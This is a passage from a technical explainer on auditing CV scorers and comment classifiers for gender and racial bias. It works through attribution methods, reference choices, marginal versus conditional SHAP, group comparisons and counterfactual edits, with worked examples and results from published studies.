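The same scorer is used in every row, and it always penalises the word. When the reference contains the word, the explanation appears to show no bias. The only sign of the penalty is that experience receives 0.30 instead of 0.35, which a reader wouldn't notice without the other row.

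In all three methods, an input with the same value in the case and the reference gets no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal can therefore pick a reference that matches the applicant on age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. That may help the applicant, but in an audit it would always hide age discrimination. Comparing a rejected woman with a typical successful woman would hide sex discrimination in the same way.

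The coding of the data can cause this by accident, because many programs use zeros as the reference and the meaning of zero depends on the coding. Chen and colleagues explain one man's prediction from a linear model of height, weight and gender. With a reference of all zeros, gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded 0, but −10 if men are coded 1 in an equivalent model. Similarly, if the invented scorer's developers had stored "word absent" as 1 and "word present" as 0, the candidate with the word would match the all-zeros reference and the penalty would vanish.

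Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, recommends giving the proxies the values of the advantaged group (the one with the higher rate of favourable outcomes) instead of their averages. This is sound because an average reference can make part of a penalty look like a bonus. Suppose half of the CVs contain the word, so that its average value is 0.5. For applicants without experience, the word then gets −0.1 when it is present and +0.1 when it is absent, so half of the penalty appears as a bonus for those whose CVs lack the word. Against a reference without the word, the figures are −0.2 and 0, which match the rule as the employer would write it down. Barach gives a different reason, that an average reference could produce a shift even in a decision that used no protected information. This is mistaken, since no replacement value can change the score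 if the model ignores the input.

Averaging over many references also dilutes the penalty. If half the references are blank CVs and half contain only the word, the candidate's attribution for the word is the average of −0.25 and 0, or −0.125. The dilution is much smaller for a rare proxy. If only 2% of the references contained the word, as with the women's rugby club line in the earlier example, the attribution would be −0.245.

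Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, interpret every attribution as a contrastive explanation of why one person got their score when a reference group got theirs. They invent a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman, in a pool that is 90% male. When a man who is good at lifting is compared with the whole pool, being male gets a credit of only 0.10, because most of the pool is also male. For a woman compared with the same pool, the attribution for sex would be −0.90. It is therefore worth explaining the scores of people the model may have harmed, not only those of typical applicants.

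Some researchers use a separate reference for each group. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses the average inputs of people in the same group with the same true label, on the grounds that one overall reference can distort what is normal for a group. In an audit, it makes sense to compare each person with more than one group's reference. Comparing a woman with a reference based on qualified women shows how she differs from them, while comparing her with one based on qualified men can reveal a penalty that all the women share.

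For most audits, a good starting point is a reference that lacks the suspected proxy but has the same qualifications, as in the last row of the table. The word's attribution is then its full effect on this candidate's score, −0.30. Because only one input changes, the attribution amounts to a counterfactual edit, so the auditor must already suspect that input. Finding inputs to suspect requires broader references, preferably several.

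For text and images, it isn't obvious which reference input should represent "nothing". Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros for text. It isn't a real word, but they found that it works well, since unimportant words tend to have small vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask symbol, which replaced hidden words during the model's training, and argues that models trained only to predict the next word have no such reference and never learned to treat zeros as missing information. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes three options for the language model RoBERTa: the mask symbol, the padding symbol that fills out short texts, and the average of all word vectors. None of these references compares "she" with "he", so if the auditor wants to know how the model would have treated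 a man, the reference should contain the male word.

For images, the usual reference is a black picture. A black pixel matches it and gets no credit, and dark pixels tend to get little because the formula multiplies by the distance from black. In an audit of a face model for racial bias, this could understate the role of darker skin.

### Two ways to fill in absent inputs

SHAP software commonly fills in absent inputs with values from many people and averages the resulting scores. Those values can come from everyone in the data, which gives marginal Shapley values, or only from people who match the candidate on the inputs that are present, which gives conditional Shapley values. The two can differ greatly.

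Suppose half of the applicants in a pool are men, every man has experience and no woman does. A model gives 1 to applicants with experience and 0 to the rest. It also receives each applicant's sex but ignores it. The average score is 0.5 and each man scores 1, so an attribution method has 0.5 to divide between a man's experience and his sex.

When the method fills in his experience from the whole pool, fixing his sex as male leaves the average score at 0.5. Knowing his sex adds nothing, whether or not his experience is already known, so sex gets 0 and experience gets 0.5.

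We can instead fill in the missing inputs only from people who match him on the fixed ones. When we fix his sex as male, we draw his experience from the men. They all have experience, so the average score rises to 1. Sex adds 0.5 if we fix it first and 0 if we fix it second, an average of 0.25. The same calculation gives experience 0.25, so the two inputs share the credit equally.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this mathematical example to argue for filling in from everyone, which is the marginal version. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output, and changing one input does not change the others. An explanation of the model should therefore not treat a change in one input as information about another. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal version as an easier approximation.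 Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is correct, and they warn against attempts to "improve" it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's inputs to the average one by one, starting with those that had the highest attributions. Predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the inputs by marginal values, because the conditional values gave credit to inputs that the model barely used. In a second experiment, they wanted to learn about the world rather than the model, and looked for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. They found more of these genes with the conditional values.

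In an audit, the marginal version shows whether the model uses an input, and the conditional version shows whether the input carries information about the score. An auditor who confuses the two can understate a model's use of a forbidden input or report use where there is none. In Merrick and Taly's example of a moving company, the model uses only sex, but everyone who is good at lifting is male. The conditional version gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, which makes a purely sexist rule look half legitimate. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the conditional version can also give a large attribution to a forbidden input that an employer has kept out of the calculation. Their linear model of diabetes did not use seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional version gave all seven nonzero attributions.

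But a marginal value of zero for sex doesn't show that a model is unbiased. The simple scorer above ignores sex and still selects every man and no woman. In the FairCVtest network, a marginal attribution can reveal the bias only through the photograph, the biography or another proxy.

The conditional version can give credit to an attribute that the model never receives. Chen and Janizek's team trained a mortality model without body mass index, but the conditional values still gave it some importance because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They suggest using this to detect reliance on a sensitive attribute that the developers excluded, though they add that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. However, sex will get credit both if the model penalises women through a proxy and if it counts only experience and women in the pool happen to have less of it. In FairCVtest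 the merit scores should be about equal between the sexes, so a large conditional attribution to sex in the Biased network, with almost none in the Neutral one, would suggest that the planted penalty was the cause, but real applicant pools rarely allow that comparison.

Filling in values from all applicants is easy, but it creates applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of experience, and the model's scores for them may be unreliable. Correlated inputs can also make attributions unstable. Filling in values from matching applicants avoids most such combinations but requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another. Hardly anyone matches on a precise value, such as the height of 5.879 feet in an example from Chen and Covert's survey. When every value in the data is unique, each applicant matches only themselves, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that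 all inputs then get equal credit, regardless of the model. The usual remedy is to estimate the missing values or the resulting scores with a second model, which adds its own errors. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large networks pre-trained on tables for this purpose.

An auditor should check which version the software computes, because both are called SHAP. Kernel SHAP normally fills in missing features with values from everyone in the data, while Tree SHAP can compute either version. The 2026 survey by Popoola and Sheppard still defines SHAP with the conditional formula.

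*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which separates an input's direct contribution from the part that passes through other inputs. In the pool where only men have experience, sex doesn't contribute directly to the simple scorer's output. It would contribute indirectly if discrimination had kept women out of the jobs that provide experience, but not if the difference had a cause unrelated to sex. The method can't distinguish these cases from the data alone, so the auditor has to supply a diagram of what causes what.

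## Finding the inputs that carry the unfairness

An attribution explains one applicant's score. To find what lies behind a gap between groups, an auditor has to attribute the scores of many applicants and compare the results. The search starts from the whole disparity and works down to single inputs:

1. Attribute the scores of a large sample from each group, with the same reference inputs for everyone.
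2. Average each input's attributions within each group, and subtract one average from the other.
3. List the inputs with the largest differences.
4. Sort them into merit, proxies and disputed inputs.

Software can do everything except the sorting, which depends on the job and on what the employer may lawfully consider.

### Comparing attributions between groups

An applicant's attributions add up to the difference between their score and the reference's. If everyone has the same reference, its score cancels out when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

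$$\bar f_{\text{men}} - \bar f_{\text{women}} = \sum_i \bigl(\bar\phi_{i,\text{men}} - \bar\phi_{i,\text{women}}\bigr).$$

The bars stand for group averages, and each term is the part of the gap that one input accounts for. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP.

Suppose the invented scorer from the previous section rates equal numbers of men and women. Relevant experience is a little more common among the men (70% against 60%), and half of each group have a letter of recommendation. The word "women's" appears in 40% of the women's CVs, whether or not they have experience, and in none of the men's. With a blank CV as the reference, the average Shapley values are:

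| Input | Men | Women | Difference | Average size, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.280 | 0.228 | 0.052 | 0.254 |
| Recommendation | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| The word "women's" | 0 | −0.092 | 0.092 | 0.046 |

The differences add up to 0.144, the gap between the men's average score (0.630) and the women's (0.486). The word accounts for 64% of that gap, yet it ranks last on the usual measure of feature importance, shown in the last column. An auditor who looks only at the most important inputs overall can easily miss a proxy, because most of those inputs matter equally for everyone.

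The women have less experience, which explains 0.040 of the 0.052 on the line for experience. The other 0.012 comes from the scorer's last term, which gives women less credit for experience if their CVs contain the word. So part of the penalty is counted under experience, which most people would regard as merit.

This sum explains a gap in average scores, but a shortlist depends on the scores near the cutoff, so the comparison is worth repeating for applicants close to it.

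### The words in a biased CV scorer

In a 2025 experiment, Peña and colleagues searched for the words that revealed an applicant's sex to a model that scored CVs. The model received no photograph. BERT or RoBERTa converted the biography into 768 numbers, two layers of 300 and 20 units condensed them, and a final unit combined the result with the seven competencies. The researchers kept the language models' weights fixed and trained only the later layers, on either the merit scores or the gender-biased ones.

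They then ran Integrated Gradients on the two biased scorers, with a row of padding symbols as the reference text. They took the 20 most relevant tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from each CV. They divided the CVs by sex and by the four job sectors, then listed the 30 tokens that most often made the top 20 in each of the eight groups, leaving out stop words, adverbs and verbs with little meaning.

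Many of the listed words were related to the sector, which is a good sign because suitability for the sector counts towards the merit score. The lists also contained the openly gendered words that the collectors of the biographies had once removed by hand. Other words were less obvious. "Husband" was on BERT's list for women in education. "Family" was on BERT's list for women in health care and RoBERTa's for women in law. "Children" was on both models' lists for women in education, but not on the lists for men. In education, the women's words also included "psychology" and "health", while the men's included "technology", "engineering" and "economics".

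These lists are cruder than a comparison of average attributions because they count how often a word reached the top 20, which depends partly on how often people write it. If three times as many women as men mention children, the word can be three times as frequent in the women's top 20s even if the scorer gives it the same weight for everyone. The lists also don't distinguish words that raised the score from words that lowered it. Peña and colleagues report no lists for the scorers trained on merit scores. Such lists would have helped separate the planted bias from ordinary differences in how men and women describe themselves.

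### Merit, proxy or disputed

"Husband" is a proxy for gender because it has nothing to do with teaching and, in these biographies, nearly always means that the applicant is a woman. "Children" is harder to classify because it can describe either the job or family life. One teacher's biography may mention her work with children who have dyslexia, and another's may mention that she lives in Ohio with her husband and three children. An attribution for "children" averaged over many CVs mixes the two uses.

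Peña and colleagues concede that "children" is an expected word in the education sector, but they count it as a sign of social bias because its absence from the men's list fits the stereotype of women as carers. The word may have reached the women's list because it helped the scorer recognise teachers, which is legitimate, or women. An auditor could read the sentences to see whether "children" indicates a teacher or a woman, then check whether it has the same effect on the scores of male and female teachers. Until then, the word belongs among the disputed inputs.

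Even whole categories of information can be disputed. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 artificial CVs from US population statistics and had four language models and four vision-language models score them. The researchers classed education and work experience as job-relevant, and name and address as proxies. They then estimated how much of the effect of sex or race on the score passed through each class. To estimate the effect of sex through qualifications, they held names and addresses fixed and calculated the difference between the expected scores under the women's and the men's distributions of education and experience. The result depends on whether names and addresses are held at the women's values or the men's, so they averaged the two results, which is the Shapley calculation for two players.

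In 53 of their 120 tests, significant effects passed through both qualifications and proxies. The disparity was due to qualifications alone in only 6 tests, and to proxies alone in another 6. In 6 more, the effect through these inputs and the remaining direct effect had opposite signs and cancelled out, leaving a total effect close to zero. A selection ratio would not have revealed either effect.

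Yu and colleagues say their division is one of several plausible choices and may change with the job and the jurisdiction. An address is irrelevant for a programmer who works from home, but it may matter for a surgeon who has to reach the hospital within half an hour. Yu and colleagues count education as merit, while Mougan and colleagues, who studied a model that predicts income, call it a "highly discriminatory proxy" for race. Both can be true, so the auditor has to decide how much education the job requires.

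Inputs labeled as merit can also carry unfairness. When Barach corrected the decisions his audit had flagged in the Adult and Compas data, the selection ratio rose substantially but stayed below the legal threshold. He attributes this to the remaining correlation between the merit inputs and the protected attributes.

### Masking the words and retraining

Peña and colleagues then replaced the words they had found, and the applicants' names, with the mask symbol. They retrained both scorers on the same gender-biased scores and examined the top 500 of the 4,800 validation CVs. In the table, recall is the share of the 250 men or 250 women with the best merit scores who made the shortlist.

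| Scorer | Training | Women on the shortlist | Selection ratio | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Merit scores | 51.4% | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| BERT | Biased scores | 30.6% | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| BERT | Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 0.969 | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| RoBERTa | Merit scores | 52.2% | 0.916 | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| RoBERTa | Biased scores | 33.0% | 0.493 | 83.6% | 56.0% |
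| RoBERTa | Biased scores, words masked | 51.0% | 0.961 | 71.6% | 74.4% |

Masking removed nearly all of the disparity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between men's and women's scores fell from 0.310 to 0.027 with BERT and from 0.339 to 0.017 with RoBERTa. The masked scorers' ratios are higher than those of the scorers trained on merit, but the difference could easily be chance. If a lottery filled the 500 places, the number of women would have a standard deviation of about 11, and these four shortlists are all within about one standard deviation of an even split.

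The shortlists also became more accurate. The biased BERT scorer found 137 of the 250 best women, and the masked one found 191. The number of best men found fell from 219 to 186, but overall recall rose from 71.2% to 75.4%. The scorer trained on merit reached 78.2%. Peña and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the biased training scores. If a network can't detect which applicants are women, the penalty acts like random noise in the scores, which makes merit harder to learn. Masking may also have removed some words that helped the scorer identify the sector.

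The paper reports no control run with as many other words masked. Such a run would probably have left most of the bias in place, because biographies repeat their pronouns and a single surviving "she" reveals the applicant's sex. A run that masked only names and pronouns would be more informative. In the Agnostic scenario of the earlier study, which combined hand-scrubbed biographies with altered face numbers, the selection ratio had already reached 0.89. Perhaps the obvious words did most of the work in the new experiment as well, and "husband" and "family" added little. Without that comparison, it's hard to judge how much the attributions found that a person with a list of gendered words would have missed. (The same paper also tries to remove sex from a hidden layer by adversarial training, which left somewhat larger gaps.)

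Retraining also limits what can be concluded about the original scorers, because the masked scorer is a new network that learned from different inputs. Its fairness means that the masked words together carried almost everything a scorer needed to learn the penalty. Testing whether the original BERT scorer marked a particular woman down for the word "husband" requires changing her CV while keeping the scorer unchanged.

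### Guessing the group from the attributions

Comparing attributions one input at a time can miss a disparity between groups. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a score that equals one coin flip minus another, where heads is 1 and tails is 0. One group is the people whose two flips match, and the other is the people whose flips differ. Each flip's attributions have the same distribution in both groups. But everyone whose flips match scores 0, while half of the others score 1 and rank at the top.

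Their Equal Treatment test therefore uses all of a person's attributions together. A model passes if the whole list of attributions is statistically independent of group membership:

$$\phi(X) \perp Z.$$

The auditor trains a second classifier, which Mougan and colleagues call an inspector, to predict the group from the attributions alone. They use one third of the data to train the model, another third to train the inspector, and the rest to test the inspector. They measure the inspector's performance by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

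An earlier proposal, *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020), used only the SHAP value of the protected attribute and treated an average size well above zero as a violation of demographic parity. Mougan and colleagues prove that this test works for a linear model with independent inputs, but give a counterexample with dependent inputs. Proxies depend on the protected attribute by definition, so the test can fail in the cases that matter most here.

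Any model that passes the Equal Treatment test also has demographic parity, because a score is just the sum of its attributions and a constant. The reverse is not true. Mougan and colleagues trained models on US census data and compared racial groups in 36 ways. In every comparison the inspector did better with the attributions than with the scores, and sometimes the scores revealed almost nothing:

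| The model predicts | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Same address a year earlier | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| A commute of over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |

When they assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501, as it should be.

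The test also works better than an inspector trained on the raw inputs. In a simulation, one input was correlated with the group but had no effect on the outcome, so a model did not need to use it. An inspector trained on the inputs gave a false positive, while one trained on the attributions stayed near 0.5, because an input that a model doesn't use gets an attribution of zero.

A high AUC shows that the inputs' contributions to the model's scores differ between groups. Those differences may be legitimate, so the auditor still has to sort the inputs. Suppose a scorer adds up education and experience with equal weights, and in one pool the women have more education and the men more experience. The same rule applies to everyone, yet the attributions reveal people's sex. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), by one of the test's inventors, therefore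 goes too far in saying that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. The inventors' own example of hidden unequal treatment also uses a model that simply adds two inputs.

The AUC also doesn't measure how much harm the difference does. In the example with the word "women's", 40% of the women have a nonzero attribution for the word and none of the men do. An inspector can reach an AUC of 0.70 from that alone, whether the word lowers an applicant's score by 0.2 points or 0.0002. The auditor should report both the AUC and the gap in scores.

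A value near 0.5 can also mean that the inspector is weak. For one income model, a decision tree inspector scored 0.634 and a logistic regression inspector scored 0.821 on the same attributions, so it makes sense to try several and rely on the best one. If that inspector is a simple model, its coefficients also indicate which inputs differ most between the groups, which gives another list of inputs that may carry the unfairness.

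Mougan and colleagues tested their method only on tabular data. Grouping FairCVtest's inputs into nine players, as in the previous section, would give the inspector nine attributions per applicant. A high AUC driven by the photograph's attribution would be strong evidence of bias, since the photograph is irrelevant to merit.

### Rules learned from the same CVs

In *Symbolic AI for XAI*, Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2020) explained scores from the first version of FairCVtest with if-then rules instead of attributions. Their method, learning from interpretation transition (LFIT), treats a system as a black box and searches for the smallest sets of conditions that always lead to a given result. For example, when the only inputs were sex, education and experience, an applicant with education at level 4 and experience at level 3 received the top score. Such rules need discrete values, so the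 researchers rounded the scores to four levels and dropped the photographs. They also gave the method each applicant's sex and ethnicity.

They then counted how often the rules for high scores required the applicant to be a man or a woman. With unbiased scores, 48.8% of these conditions required a man, compared with 78.1% with gender-biased scores. In the ethnicity test, the share for the favoured group rose from 33.4% to 65.9%. These percentages count each rule once, however many CVs it fits.

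Sex appeared in far fewer conditions than most other inputs, even in the rules for biased scores. The planted bias was therefore visible in the change between the two sets of rules, much as the word "women's" stands out in a comparison of groups but not in a ranking by importance. A language skill also unexpectedly became more prominent in the rules when the scores were biased by gender, and the creators of the data confirmed that they had added a random link between that skill and sex.

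It's not clear, however, whether the rules describe the neural network. Ortega and colleagues call the rules its digital twin, but they also say the results to be explained are the score labels in the data set. If they fitted the rules to those labels, they found the bias in the training data, which might differ from the bias a network learns. And because sex was one of the method's inputs, the experiment is little evidence of whether the method can find proxies for sex when sex is missing.

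### Flagging biased predictions and choosing a fairer model

The largest numerical test of attributions as a bias detector comes from another field, toxic comment detection. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that label online comments as toxic or harmless, using two collections of comments that mention a race, gender or religion. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, trained for the task, and three small chat models, prompted to do it.

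For each comment they computed two numbers. Reliance is the attribution of the word that names a group, such as "black" or "Muslim" (if there are several, the one with the largest attribution). Unfairness is the change in the predicted probability when another group's word replaces it. If attributions can identify biased predictions, comments with high reliance should also have high unfairness. Wang and colleagues measured this by correlation, separately for each group and each predicted label, and averaged the absolute values. These are some of their results for race:

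| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B (a chat model) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, vector length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, vector length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, vector average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion removes a word and measures how much the prediction changes. The gradient methods give each word a vector of numbers, which is reduced to a single number by taking either its average or its norm. Positive and negative numbers cancel in the average but not in the norm. The choice between the two can matter more than the choice of method, as the two rows for Integrated Gradients show.

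The best methods helped find biased predictions in practice. When Wang and colleagues flagged the half of 4,000 Qwen predictions with the highest gradient lengths, swapping the group word changed the flagged predictions by 5.02 percentage points on average and the others by 0.09. Asking the model about bias worked much worse. Qwen's answers indicated bias in only 86 of the 4,000 cases, and the swap changed those predictions less than the rest.

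The task was easier than an audit of CVs for two reasons. Occlusion deletes a word and the unfairness measure replaces the same word, so some agreement between them is almost guaranteed. The researchers also knew in advance which words to look at. They tested an incomplete list by computing reliance from a few pronouns while measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender, and detection worked almost as well. But they didn't test whether the method could discover a proxy like "children".

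The same attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues made seven versions of each trained model and four of each chat model, most of them with some treatment meant to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance, measured on 200 to 500 validation comments, and compared this with the ranking by average unfairness on the test comments. As a benchmark, they also ranked the versions by unfairness on the validation comments. For the chat models, the benchmark matched the test ranking exactly, with a rank correlation of 1. Some attribution methods did well for a particular model and type of bias, but none consistently matched the benchmark, and they were also worse at identifying the fairest version. The correlations for the chat models are coarse, because swapping two adjacent versions out of four lowers a perfect 1 to 0.8, but the attributions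 did worse than the benchmark across several models and both collections.

The two findings are compatible because a correlation within one model ignores the scale of its attributions. Suppose model A has reliance values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three comments, and swapping the group word changes its predictions by 2, 4 and 6 points. For model B, the reliance values are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the changes are 1, 1.5 and 2 points. Within each model, predictions with higher reliance are always more biased. But comparing the models by average reliance would wrongly suggest that B is more biased, since A has lower average reliance (0.2 against 0.6) but higher average unfairness (4 points against 1.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened in their experiment, because the treatments that reduce bias also change how a model's attributions relate to its behaviour.

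An employer choosing between two CV scorers should therefore compare the shortlists they produce and how their scores change when CVs are edited. This often takes less compute too, since some attribution methods run the model many times to explain each prediction.

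## Checking a suspected input by changing it

Comparing attributions between groups gives an auditor a list of suspected inputs. The next step is to change one of them and see whether the score moves. Du and colleagues call this the bottom-up approach, because a person chooses the suspects first, whereas a top-down search starts from the inputs with the highest attributions. The procedure is short:

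1. Choose an input that may be a proxy.
2. Change it in one case and keep everything else the same.
3. Score both versions with the same model.
4. Repeat this for many similar cases and average the differences.

If $x_i'$ is case $i$ after the edit, the average effect over $n$ cases is

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i) - f(x_i')\bigr].$$

Each case is compared only with itself, so differences in qualifications between the groups can't distort the result.

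In the invented scorer's applicant pool, deleting the word "women's" from the CVs that contain it raises the score by 0.3 for applicants with relevant experience and by 0.2 for the others. The gap between men's and women's average scores shrinks by 0.104, from 0.144 to 0.040. Shapley values had assigned only 0.092 of the gap to the word, because they assigned part of its penalty to experience.

### The first-name test

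Du and colleagues illustrate the approach with an early test of sentiment systems, which estimate the emotion in a text. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, generated 8,640 sentences from eleven templates. Many differed only in a first name, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking". Twenty of the names were common among African Americans and 20 among European Americans. Fifty teams in a 2018 competition ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for, and submitted 219 sets of scores.

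For each of 144 combinations of template and emotion word, the researchers compared the average score for the African American names with the average for the European American names. The table shows how many submissions consistently gave higher scores to one set of names. Because they ran 438 tests, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438.

| Emotion scored | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
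|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive sentiment | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Du and colleagues summarise this as neural networks consistently linking African American names with negative emotions. That is a little too strong, since some submissions showed the opposite pattern and not all of the systems were neural networks. The differences were also small, on average less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

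The test also can't identify where a system learned its bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's own simple system, trained only on the competition's tweets, gave very slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, the opposite of the common pattern. That pattern may therefore have come from the word vectors and other resources that many teams added.

An average can also hide large effects on individual cases when changing a word raises some scores and lowers others. In a parallel test of gender, 12 of the 46 submissions for anger showed no significant difference between sentences about women and sentences about men. But when these submissions scored the woman's sentence higher, the difference averaged 0.042, and when they scored the man's higher, it averaged 0.043. These differences were larger than those in the 21 submissions that consistently gave women higher anger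 scores, which averaged 0.019 and 0.014 respectively.

### Finding the decisions that changed

An applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs to know whether a proxy changed that particular decision. Barach tests this by giving the applicant the advantaged group's values for the protected attributes and proxies, while keeping the merit inputs fixed. The shift is

$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0}),$$

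where $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x_{P \to 0})$ is the score after the edit. A negative shift means that the proxies lowered the score. The test flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, and counts a rejected applicant as harmed if the edited version would have advanced. It needs only two scores per applicant, so an auditor can run it on a vendor's software.

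Suppose that a scorer starts everyone at 30 points, adds points for merit, subtracts points for proxies, and shortlists applicants with at least 60.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from merit inputs | +32 | +10 |
| Points from proxies | −4 | −20 |
| Score | 58 | 20 |
| Score after the edit | 62 | 40 |
| Proxies' share of total attribution | 11% | 67% |
| Effect on the decision | Rejection becomes shortlisting | None |

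The proxies lowered B's score by five times as many points as A's, but only A lost a place on the shortlist. An auditor who started with the largest attributions or the largest shifts in score would wrongly review B first, because neither measure includes the distance to the cutoff. The auditor has to compare each person's scores before and after the change with the cutoff. B's penalty is still a fault in the scorer, and it would have kept her off the shortlist if the cutoff had been 30.

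Barach tried the test on a logistic regression trained on the Adult data, with sex, race and being over forty among its inputs. Four signals competed to identify the decisions that the edit changed:

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cutoff | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Proxies' share of total attribution | 0.265 |

The attribution share did worse than chance. It tends to be high for applicants whose merit contributes little, and these applicants are usually far below the cutoff, like applicant B.

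The shift probably did well because the model is a logistic regression, where a given penalty moves a score most when the score is near 50%. One rejected woman in the data scored 28.1, and the edit raised her score to 66.3. If these scores are probabilities on a scale of 100, the same penalty would lower another applicant's score only from 5 to 1. Large shifts therefore occur mostly near a cutoff of 50, which may not be true of other types of model.

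The woman's case also shows a weakness in the test's itemised explanation. It lists −9.83 points for sex, −7.16 for age and −4.52 for race, which add up to only 21.5 of the 38.1 points she lost. The list comes from a linear approximation of the scorer, while the 38.1-point shift comes from the scorer itself, so the shift is more reliable.

The AUC of 0.963 is weak evidence of how well the test would find discrimination defined by an independent standard, because the edit that produces the shift also determines which decisions count as changed. This favours the shift over the other signals. An auditor who has the scores from before and after the edit already knows which decisions changed and doesn't need to predict them. FairCVtest would allow a stricter test, because its merit scores show who deserved to be shortlisted.

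Most of the changed decisions also weren't harmful. The edit changed 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.90% of all decisions went from rejection to acceptance. The other 7.1% went from acceptance to rejection. This is surprising because the advantaged group's values shouldn't normally lower a score. Age may be the reason. Barach counts people over forty as disadvantaged, as employment law does, but older workers often earn more, and the model was predicting income.

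Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the harmed applicants. Finding 90% of them this way requires reviewing 54% of all decisions. A list of the rejections that the edit reversed would include all of them and cover 0.9% of decisions.

### Separating wording from a stated race

An audit can also edit two things, separately and then together, to test whether one edit changes the effect of the other. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with six open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They varied the wording of the job posting instead of the CV. Each of the 20 jobs had one posting with inclusive language, such as "equal employment opportunity", and another with what they call coded-exclusion language, such as "seamless cultural fit".

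In one experiment, each model played a job seeker of a stated race and rated its interest in the job from 1 to 10. The researchers then repeated the experiment with no race stated, which isolates the effect of the wording. Each average covers 120 ratings, one for each posting from each model.

| Race stated | Inclusive wording | Coded wording | Change | Change beyond wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
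| None | 8.18 | 7.45 | −0.73 | – |
| White | 8.11 | 7.42 | −0.68 | About 0 |
| Asian American | 8.43 | 7.35 | −1.08 | −0.35 |
| Hispanic American | 8.52 | 7.27 | −1.25 | −0.52 |
| Black | 8.48 | 6.88 | −1.60 | −0.87 |

The last column combines two effects. Stating that the job seeker was Black raised the rating by 0.30 with inclusive wording and lowered it by 0.57 with coded wording. For Asian Americans, the increase was 0.25 and the decrease was 0.10. For Hispanic Americans, they were 0.34 and 0.18. So most of the extra drop for Asian and Hispanic Americans came from losing the increase they had received with inclusive wording.

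In a second experiment, the models played a recruiter and rated how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. Coded wording lowered the average rating for Black candidates from 8.45 to 6.25 and for white candidates from 7.16 to 6.16. White candidates had the lowest average with either wording, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the drop as a penalty for non-white candidates. These averages are also pooled across models that behaved differently. Mistral rated non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the wording was coded, and Gemma rated them up to 2.03 points above white ones when it was inclusive.

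The gender results had a similar pattern. When the researchers replaced cooperative language with competitive language and changed the job titles to match, the recruiter's average rating fell from 7.53 to 6.72 for women and from 7.11 to 6.85 for men. Women went from 0.42 points above men to only 0.13 below them. With the titles hidden, ratings still fell by 0.69 for women and 0.28 for men, so the descriptions accounted for most of the drop.

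These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a stated race or sex, as the researchers acknowledge. The recruiter prompt gave no information about the candidate's qualifications, so a model had little else to base its answer on. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A real CV would provide more relevant information, but also more indirect clues to the candidate's race or sex.

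### Making a realistic edit

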